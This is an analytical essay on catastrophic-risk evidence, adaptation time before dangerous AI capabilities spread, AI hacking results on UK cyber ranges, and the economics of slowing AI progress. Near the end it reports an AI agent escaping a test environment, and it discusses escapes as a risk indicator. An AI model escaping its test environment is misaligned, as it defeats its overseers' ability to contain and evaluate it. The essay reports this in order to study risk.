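Much of Kemp's evidence comes from bones, since taller people have usually eaten better and been ill less often. *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp, reports that by the end of the Western Roman Empire people were eight centimetres shorter than they would have been if earlier trends had continued. People began to grow taller again after the empire fell. Kemp also cites Somalia, whose government collapsed in 1991. Speaking from memory, he told Wismayer that over the next decade maternal mortality there fell by 30 per cent and extreme poverty by 20 per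 cent.

This evidence calls for caution. Skeletons from after a collapse belong to the survivors and their descendants, who may have eaten well because there were fewer people to feed. The Black Death reduced inequality in Europe, as Kemp says, but it did so by killing up to half the population. Somalia's gains followed a famine in 1992 that killed some 200,000 people. Bryan Ward-Perkins, an archaeologist and historian writing two decades before Kemp, found that after the fall of Rome good pottery and tiled roofs almost disappeared from Britain and that even the cattle got smaller.

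Kemp expects a modern collapse to be harsher than earlier ones. He compares today's world to a ladder that has lost its rungs, so that the higher people climb, the further they fall. Most Romans grew food and could carry on without an emperor. Today more than half of humanity lives in cities, and about half depends on food grown with synthetic fertiliser. A failing government may also have nuclear weapons.

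Industrial society has never collapsed everywhere at once, so the evidence is partial. Male life expectancy in Russia fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994, as the Soviet Union broke up, although most farms and power stations kept running. West Germany and Japan were in ruins in 1945 but had regained their pre-war incomes by the late 1950s. They had outside help, which would not exist if every country had collapsed. If a large modern region lost its power and transport for months and then recovered by itself, that would be evidence against Kemp's ladder.

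Manheim explains that firms scrap old equipment and experienced workers retire, so after a few generations of technology nobody can go back to the earlier way of doing things. This can happen without anyone inventing anything dangerous. Weak points in supply chains are also hard to see from inside any one firm. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut. Researchers studying other industries found that 12 to 13 per cent of firms' direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further back.

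He adds that moderate spending on reliability can make the eventual failure worse. Suppose a system grows by 3 per cent a year. If it fails about once a decade, it will be a third larger at each failure than at the one before. If engineers cut failures to one every 50 years, the system will be more than four times as large at each failure as at the last, and fewer people will remember how to manage without it.

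A collapse, though, requires three conditions at once: simpler alternatives must be gone, failures must be rare enough for complexity to build up, and the failures must spread or share a single cause. The evidence for shared causes is strong, but the losses so far have been modest. Carmakers ran short of some paint colours. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, but nearly all the machines were working again in about a week. The claim that failures spread through connected systems is therefore fairly well supported, while Manheim's stronger claim that collapse eventually becomes almost certain remains a conjecture. Outages that became rarer but longer would support him, but if they stayed short as the systems grew, he would probably be wrong.

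### Estimating what nobody has seen

Errors that leave no survivors cannot appear in any historical record, so researchers have to estimate their likelihood. Cremer and Kemp list some of these estimates. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and the astronomer Martin Rees put the chance of collapse or extinction by 2100 at one in two. The best guesses for extinction from natural causes are no higher than 0.05 per cent a century. If these numbers are right, nearly all the danger comes from human technology.

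Cremer and Kemp don't trust these estimates. For one thing, the estimates are for different events. Ord's one in six is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction, though newspapers have often reported it as the chance of extinction alone. What counts as potential also depends on one's values. Under Bostrom's original definition, a billion years of fair and comfortable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, though many people would be happy with that future.

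They also object to the usual method of listing hazards and judging whether each could kill everyone. Disaster specialists also consider how exposed and vulnerable people are, and whether the response might do harm. For example, governments might cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. This could be fairly safe until a war or a solar storm stopped the flights, when the postponed warming would arrive very quickly. A list of separate hazards would omit that danger, so the estimates could be too low as easily as too high.

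These estimates will not be tested soon. A risk of one in six per century is about 0.18 per cent a year, which leaves a 96 per cent chance of getting through the next 25 years. Even a risk of one in two per century leaves an 84 per cent chance. People who survive to 2051 will therefore have learned very little about which estimate was better. Bostrom's belief that humanity has survived so far by luck is also hard to test, and Ćirković remarks that luck is notoriously difficult to prove. The same problem applies to Kemp, who gives Wismayer no percentage but says that self-inflicted collapse is the most likely outcome for the modern world.

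Given this uncertainty, Hanson worries that policy based on extreme and unlikely scenarios will go wrong, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. The risk is greater because some of those scenarios call for more government and others for less. His worry is a reason for caution about drastic remedies, but a weaker argument against modest ones, such as having a second team check a dangerous experiment before anyone runs it. Those checks would also produce some of the missing data. A fatal first error would look less likely if independent teams almost never found a serious mistake, and more likely if they kept finding mistakes like the one behind Castle Bravo.

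## Can defences be built before dangerous capabilities spread?

Supporters of nonproliferation and supporters of resilience disagree mainly about whether defenders have enough time. Toner's "adaptation buffer" is the time before a new capability becomes widely available. If defenders can notice the danger, build a defence and install it within that time, the defence will be ready when most attackers get the capability. If they take longer, society is exposed until they finish.

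Suppose the buffer, B, is six months and defenders need 18 months, D, to prepare. That leaves a year of exposure. Controls that doubled the buffer would cut the exposure to six months, and so would preparations that saved defenders six months. Both camps are therefore trying to shorten the exposure, one by increasing B and the other by reducing D. But D varies among defenders, and an attacker can target the slowest.

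### How long a capability stays scarce

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the usual measure of wide availability. To measure their lag behind closed models, researchers take the best open model's score and look up when a closed model first reached it. Using this method, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind as of 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

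The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. On that index, the best open models trailed by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, and the gap had widened slightly since October 2025 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar estimate based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. The closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so the open models were about 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or 4.4 months, behind. The open models' task length was doubling every 3.9 months, and if both rates held, open models would catch up in less than a year. But the gap Epoch estimated grew over part of the same period, so neither trend is a safe basis for a forecast.

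The gap between closed and open-weight models seems to be longer for hacking. In October 2026, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated the gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

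A skilled attacker may not have to wait that long. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which the consulting firm asked the models to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. When the firm added a cheap harness, software that organises a model's work, the gap between the models closed. However, these lags are mostly measured from a closed model's release, and its developer knows what it can do before then. Defenders who are told early have more time than the published figures suggest.

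### How long defenders need

Patching is one of the fastest defences. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* for 2024 found that, once a patch was available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, while mass exploitation typically began within five days. After a year, 8 per cent of the flaws remained, compared with the 1 per cent expected if organisations had kept up the same pace. The WannaCry attack reached the NHS 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited.

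Replacing encryption can take more than a decade. In 2005 Chinese researchers showed that SHA-1, a formula used to check that websites are genuine, was weaker than its designers had intended. The main browsers didn't stop accepting it until 2017. The American standards agency NIST began looking for encryption that could resist quantum computers in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024. Britain and the United States then planned to finish switching to such encryption by 2035.

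Software can quickly check an order for synthetic DNA against a list of dangerous sequences, but getting every supplier to screen properly takes much longer. Several leading suppliers formed a consortium to screen orders in 2009. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at MIT disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 flu virus and sent them to 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. A year later, a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The software's makers patched it before the paper came out, and it then caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. The patch offers no protection when a supplier doesn't screen its orders.

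Vaccines are the slowest part of a response to a new pandemic. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the covid virus in January 2020, and Moderna had designed its vaccine within days. A patient in Britain got the first dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine outside a trial that December, 11 months later. Half of humanity had received a first dose of a covid vaccine after roughly another 11 months, but in January 2022 only about a tenth of people in low-income countries had. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, wants to cut the time to a usable vaccine to 100 days. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated in 2024 that meeting this target for covid would have saved about eight million lives.

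A well-run company can patch its software within a buffer of four to seven months. Countries can't replace their encryption or vaccinate the world that quickly unless they have done most of the work before the capability appears. The need to start early favours defences that don't depend on knowing the exact threat, such as clean air and stockpiled masks. For the same reason, a few extra months from export controls most help people who have already started preparing.

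### What AI could break into in April and in December

AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tells AI models to attack them. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps. The Decoder reported that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and was also the first model to complete AISI's other range.

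The Last Ones was small and weakly defended, so AISI spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy. A security company, SpecterOps, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted weak path for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run.

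GPT-6.2 Astra passed the UK's hardest cyber test in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its median run cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run cost $429 and took nearly three times as long, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, had expected the test network to hold "for a lot longer".

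*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists considerable advantages that the models had. AISI had switched off their safeguards. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no human or AI security team was watching for intruders. An important Windows password defence was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked recent patches. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pretend to be inside the network and skip the outer computers.

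Real networks can be easier to attack in other respects, since most have old equipment and careless users, and Zero Energy had neither. A more skilled attacker could also have given the models better tools. American government testers recently broke into two real infrastructure organisations, and only one detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). The evidence is more reassuring for a company with good defences. The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

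The two AISI tests used different networks and different models, so comparing them doesn't give a rate of progress. But eight months after a model first beat a weakly defended network, two models could beat a much stronger network for a few hundred dollars. If open models stay six to seven months behind, anyone will be able to download something as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra around May or June 2027. A test in which a trained team responds to the attack would show much more about what companies could expect then.

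### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods, and they see no immediate threat to the public.

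The National Security Agency had already acted on the warning on 2 December, when it urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Some of its rules for those networks were due to take effect on 1 January anyway (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own migrations to take several years but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. The Record reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, after a briefing from the Americans, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

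This is an example of an adaptation buffer in use. As far as anyone has said, only the two companies had the capability, and they used that lead time to warn those who could act. They could recommend a defence, rather than only urge haste, because NIST had already spent eight years choosing standards for a different reason, the fear of quantum computers.

Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published two earlier attacks that its model had helped to find, one on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and one on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither attack affected any system in use. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Publishing these attacks did no harm because nobody depended on HAWK, but publishing the later methods would have shown attackers how to begin.

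The buffer may still be too short. The companies are withholding the dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how much of the buffer is left. Anthropic and OpenAI note that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing such research, and rivals can infer from the announcement that there is something to find. If open models catch up with these unreleased ones in four to seven months, they could find the same flaws by the middle of 2027. The two companies might be ready just in time, but a hospital that planned to finish in 2035 would not be.

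Some secrets need protection for longer still. Under a rule from the Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca, if x is how long information must stay secret, y is how long it takes to replace the encryption, and z is how long until somebody can break it, there is a problem whenever x + y is greater than z. Suppose a clinic's records must stay private for ten years and new encryption will take two years to install. Spies can record the clinic's traffic until then and read it later, so the old encryption has to survive for 12 years. Installing the new encryption faster would reduce y but not x.

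### Patching in a hurry

Software companies are fixing far more flaws than they used to, largely because AI is finding them. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November 2026 that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. He also said that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on most servers, had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

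Each patch can also break something. If one patch in a thousand causes an outage, a firm that installs 50 a year has about a 5 per cent chance of at least one outage. With 500 patches, the chance is 39 per cent. Firms can reduce this risk by trying an update on a few machines first, but waiting is dangerous because once a patch is public, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw.

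Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault led to the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the failures, and Microsoft denied that AI had caused its outage. But the US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

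One outage out of at least five is weak evidence that hurried patching is causing widespread trouble, but it shows that even an agency full of security experts can break its own systems while defending them. A hospital has fewer experts and more to lose from an hour without computers, so it has good reasons both to install a patch and to hesitate before doing so.

### When more effort helps the defender

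Attackers and defenders can both use AI to look for flaws, and it isn't obvious who gains. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that when both sides invest more, attackers often benefit first and defenders later. While neither side is searching hard, a little more effort helps attackers find flaws that nobody has fixed, but once both sides search exhaustively, attackers can find few flaws that defenders have missed.

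A small calculation shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the defender and the attackers each independently find any given flaw with probability p. If the defender fixes everything it finds, attackers can use about 100 × p × (1 − p) flaws. The last column of the table gives the number if a customer installs only half of the fixes.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if the customer installs every fix | Usable flaws if the customer installs half |
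|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

As tools for finding flaws improve, a customer who installs every fix is at greater risk at first and then becomes very safe, while one who installs only half the fixes keeps getting less safe. The model ignores flaws in new code, which would keep the risk from falling to zero. It also assumes that both sides start searching at the same time, but a developer can start first by testing its own software with an unreleased AI model. Epoch AI describes how Anthropic did something like this with Mythos Preview, when it launched an effort worth more than $100 million to secure critical software.

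The evidence from late 2026 looks more like the last column. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that in September software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the lower cost of attacks mainly to hacking tools that attackers combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. But according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The victims could in principle have fixed them.

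Attackers will probably keep an advantage for longer in biology than in software. A software company can copy a patch to a billion machines for almost nothing, while somebody has to manufacture each dose of vaccine, deliver it and persuade a person to take it. A program also has a finite number of flaws, which its owner can fix, but nobody can list every possible pathogen or rewrite the human immune system. An attacker needs only one pathogen that works, and defenders may not know which vaccine to make until people fall ill.

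Biological attackers do have a harder job in other ways, because they need materials, a laboratory and practical skill. Few beginners in the 2025 trial acquired that skill, even with AI. DNA screening that covers every supplier and wider use of air filters and masks could therefore shift the balance towards defence. Giving vaccine designers and weapon designers equally good AI would not be enough, because the slowest steps in producing a vaccine come after the design.

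### Why preparation goes short of money

More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, warned in August 2026 that organisations had only a "limited window" to strengthen their defences (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Such warnings are common, but funding for defences usually comes after a disaster.

One reason countries put off building defences is that other countries share the benefits. Suppose a system for making vaccines quickly would cost $10 billion a year and prevent $100 billion a year in expected losses worldwide. A country that would suffer 4 per cent of those losses gains $4 billion, so it won't pay for the system alone. A country that would suffer 25 per cent of them gains $25 billion and should build it even if nobody else contributes. Shared benefits can therefore explain why small countries wait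 for others to act, but not why a rich country the size of the United States does too.

Voters may give governments little reason to prepare. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with federal disaster spending. They reported in 2009 that voters rewarded a president's party for relief but not for preparation. Yet they estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Voters can see relief payments more easily than the damage that preparation prevents.

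Successful preparation can look unnecessary afterwards. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers that might have misread the year 2000, and very little went wrong. Many people concluded that the money had been wasted. Countries that spent much less also had few problems, which gives that view some support, but they used software that others had already paid to fix.

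Even a government with the money has to get many separate bodies to use it. David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, and in explaining why, he cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. A criminal can use an AI agent against a stranger's network without asking anyone, but a hospital's security chief who wants an agent to change settings on the hospital's own network has to persuade managers, suppliers and doctors that it won't break anything. According to the NCSC's November announcement, *Cyber chief*, "tech on the cheap" has also left British organisations exposed to flaws they should have fixed long ago.

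### Did the best-prepared countries do best against covid?

In October 2019, two months before doctors in Wuhan noticed a new pneumonia, American researchers published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first, Britain second and New Zealand 35th.

The World Health Organization estimates that the United States had about 140 extra deaths a year for every 100,000 people in 2020 and 2021, compared with a world average of about 96. New Zealand had fewer deaths than in a normal year. A 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and rates of infection or death among the infected. Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections. If the link with trust in other people was causal, raising every country to at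 least Denmark's level of such trust would have prevented about 40 per cent of infections.

That result doesn't discredit the index. Covid mainly killed old people, who make up a larger share of the population in rich countries. Rich countries also test more and record deaths better, which makes them look worse in official figures. In 2023, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues corrected for both by using estimates of excess deaths and adjusting for age. They found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths, though the United States still did much worse than its score predicted. Some of Ledesma's co-authors had worked on the index, so they had an interest in the result, but their adjustments were reasonable.

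The studies suggest that preparedness helps somewhat, but that the rankings were a poor guide to how any particular country would do. The index scored countries on their laboratories, plans and trained staff, but could not measure whether a government would use them well or whether people would follow its advice. The United States helped to produce a vaccine in record time, but in February 2020 its main public health agency sent out faulty test kits, and for several weeks officials could barely track where the virus was spreading.

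## Would slower progress be safer?

Slowing the development of dangerous capabilities gives defenders more time, but slowing progress in general delays vaccines, better encryption and the wealth that pays for them. Some economists conclude that the faster a powerful new technology improves, the more slowly society should adopt it, while others conclude that the safest rate of growth may well be high. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about where the danger comes from.

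### Waiting to find out whether a technology is safe

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy in which each industry can switch from an old, safe technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. Nobody knows at first whether it will, but people become more confident with every year that passes without a disaster. Let μ be the probability they give to a disaster ever happening, and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming. Their belief then changes at the rate

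dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

If they start at 10 per cent and λ is 5 per cent, ten quiet years bring μ down to about 6.3 per cent.

Two more assumptions make it worth waiting for this evidence. After a disaster, an industry that has switched may be unable to switch back, just as schools might find it impossible to get rid of chatbots after discovering that they harm learning. The damage also rises with productivity, because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it. An industry should therefore switch only when

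αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

Q_O and Q_N are the quality of the old and new technologies, and g_O and g_N are their yearly growth rates. α measures how well the new technology suits the industry, δ is the damage that technology would do after a disaster, η is the chance of being unable to switch back, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. The left side is the extra output from switching now, and the right side is the chance that a disaster happens and the industry can't switch back, multiplied by everything the industry would then lose.

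A higher g_N reduces ρ − g_N, which increases the loss. Suppose the old technology produces $100 million a year in some industry, growing at 1 per cent, and the new one produces $110 million. After a disaster, the new technology would do $210 million of damage a year, and there is an even chance that the industry couldn't abandon it. With the beliefs above and a discount rate of 5 per cent, the best time to switch depends on how fast the new technology grows.

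| Yearly growth of the new technology | Best time to switch |
|---|---|
| 3% | after about 3 years |
| 4% | after about 5 years |
| 4.5% | after nearly 9 years |

Waiting also sacrifices relatively little when growth is fast, since most of the benefits lie far in the future. Acemoglu and Lensman find an exception early on, when faster growth can bring adoption forward because the new technology surpasses the old one sooner. After some date, the need for caution always outweighs this effect.

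It is best to adopt a new technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, and to speed up as people become confident that no disaster is coming. Private firms tend to adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Industries may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that was disastrous for democracy. A tax that varied by industry could correct both problems, and a temporary ban in the most dangerous industries might help if such a tax wasn't feasible.

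This argument supports using a technology slowly, and only indirectly supports inventing it slowly, because Acemoglu and Lensman take its rate of improvement as given. They also assume that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If the danger shows up only in use, people learn very little from a long wait, and small trials are better. The old technology in their model is perfectly safe, so continuing to use it lowers output but never causes deaths.

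### When standing still is dangerous

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) consider a world that already has some dangerous technology, as ours has nuclear weapons. Such a world can be destroyed while it waits for further progress. That progress might lower the risk by bringing technical solutions sooner, and by making people richer and so more willing to pay for safety.

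The benefit of speed is easiest to see with a fixed yearly risk. If a dangerous period lasts T years, with a probability h of catastrophe in each, humanity's chance of getting through it is (1 − h)^T, or roughly e^(−hT). With a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, the chance of getting through 200 years is 82 per cent. If people pass through the same stages of technology in half the time, the result depends on how the faster pace changes the yearly risk.

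| Length of the dangerous period | Yearly risk | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 0.1% | 82% |
| 100 years | 0.1% | 90% |
| 100 years | 0.2% | 82% |
| 100 years | 0.3% | 74% |

Total risk depends on the yearly risk, h, multiplied by the number of years it lasts, T. Going s times as fast is therefore safer only if the yearly risk rises by less than a factor of s. If progress is twice as fast, the break-even point is when the yearly risk doubles.

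Speed helps here only because the danger ends. If the yearly risk stayed at 0.1 per cent forever, a society would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years however fast it progressed. Speed also doesn't help if the danger comes from taking each new step rather than from living with the result. Twenty experiments that each carry a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe leave an 82 per cent chance of survival whether they take 100 years or 200. If extra time for checking halved the risk of each experiment, the chance of survival would rise to 90 per cent. If haste increased the risk of each by half, the chance of survival would fall to 74 per cent.

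Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare the effect of wealth on risk to a Kuznets curve, in which something gets worse as a country develops and then improves, as air pollution often does. A poor society takes risks for growth because it needs food and housing more than protection from unlikely disasters. A rich society gains less from extra consumption and has more to lose, so it has more reason to spend on safety. If a country doubles both its income and the share it spends on safety, its safety budget quadruples.

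They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may easily be high. Faster growth gives people both more consumption and more safety up to that rate, beyond which they have to choose between the two.

### Which assumptions fit the world?

Both papers are compatible with speeding up some technologies and slowing others, which Bostrom calls differential technological development. A government could speed up work on air filters and vaccines while delaying the use of AI in power stations. The papers' models conflict when one decision about speed affects everything. This may be nearly true of AI, because the same AI system can help design a vaccine or a weapon.

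They also depend on whether governments respond to danger. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's account of wealth, a planner uses the extra money to buy safety. But the United States, one of the richest countries in history, failed to replace its stock of respirators before covid. If wealth buys more powerful technology and the safety budget doesn't keep up, the Kuznets curve never turns down. A slowdown might also fail if governments and companies did nothing useful with the extra time.

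Toby Ord estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, including a one in ten chance from AI. The risk from other causes is then somewhat less than 0.1 per cent a year. Even if advanced AI would eliminate that risk, delaying it by five years would add about 0.4 percentage points of risk. The delay would be safer overall if it cut the risk from AI from 10 per cent to below about 9.6 per cent. Ord's figures are guesses, but the result would reverse only if the other risks were many times larger or the delay barely reduced the risk from AI.

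That comparison leaves out what people lose while they wait. About 60 million people die every year, and AI might have saved some of them. So a society also has to decide how much danger it should accept in return for the benefits.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, took up this question in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He imagined an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Society can switch it off at any time and keep what it has gained. It should carry on as long as

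g > m × v,

where g is the growth rate, m is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. With these figures, society should stop when v reaches 10. Jones sets v at 6 for people today, and it rises as they get richer.

How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, v is 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption compared with today's. Society then runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one in three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that v is 7c − 1, society stops after four and a half years. By then it is 57 per cent richer and has accepted a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

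In the more cautious case, wellbeing has a maximum, and people today already have six-sevenths of it. Even infinite wealth would therefore not justify a chance of extinction above one in seven. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion for an AI that takes over the world's main decisions. A planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction, and might refuse to develop the AI if nobody could remove it. This preference reverses only if wellbeing can grow without limit, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety. The paper leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, which would add to the risk.

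Jones points out that people might accept much more danger if AI also helped them live longer, because they would then be weighing the risk of death against the chance of a longer life. Someone with 40 years left would have the same life expectancy after accepting an even chance of dying immediately or living 80 more years. But that reasoning counts only people already alive, and anyone who cares about future generations should accept far less danger.

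In 2025 Jones estimated what a country should spend to reduce the risk from AI. The United States gave up about 4 per cent of its GDP during covid to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, and many experts put the risk from AI at least that high. He found that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year, about $300 billion for the United States, could be justified without giving any weight to future generations. This assumes that extra research would reduce the risk; if it made no difference, the right amount would be zero.

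In 2024 Matt Clancy, another economist, asked what would happen if the world paused all scientific research for a year. A pause would delay better health and higher incomes, but also the knowledge that might let someone engineer a pandemic. He found that science was still strongly beneficial on average if engineered pandemics could kill many people but not end civilisation. Once he included the possibility that they could end civilisation, the answer depended on whose forecasts he used and how much he valued the distant future. In the forecasting tournament he drew on, skilled general forecasters put the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.01 per cent and specialists put it at 1 per cent, a hundredfold disagreement about biology that more economic analysis won't settle.

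### The proposals of 2026

AI companies spent the second half of 2026 discussing how to slow themselves down. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He acknowledged that delay also does harm. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes pacing as choosing how fast to go, speeding up when security and resilience are adequate and slowing down when progress threatens to overwhelm institutions. This differs from a pause. Leicht supports the idea but complains that nobody has settled what it means in practice. Amodei returned to the subject in November and proposed five principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. One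 is a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

OpenAI made a more specific proposal. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written in September that no laboratory could responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested a measure that all developers could share. A week later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI,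 partly for medicine and defence against cyberattacks.

OpenAI says it has already accepted some delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that a cautious company doesn't fall behind.

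### Perplexity as a speed limit

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If the model gives each word that comes next a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2; if it gives each a quarter, 4. Perplexity is e^L, where L, the loss, is the average of −ln(p) over all the words (or fragments of words), and p is the probability the model gave to each. Developers measure it after pretraining, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text, and before reinforcement learning, which trains it to solve problems and behave as an assistant.

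OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample from its own codebase. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for the latest models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that most of the improvement was recent. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. The sample is small, and Ord has suggested that the way OpenAI measured the loss may have produced the acceleration. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) doubts Ord's explanation.

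If humanity were passing through the stages of AI seven times as fast, the speed would reduce total risk only if the yearly risk rose less than sevenfold. Nobody can measure that risk directly, but serious incidents offer a clue. If progress doubled in speed and the yearly number of escapes from test environments more than doubled, each stage would be more dangerous than at the old pace. If companies published perplexity and reported incidents honestly, outsiders could make this comparison.

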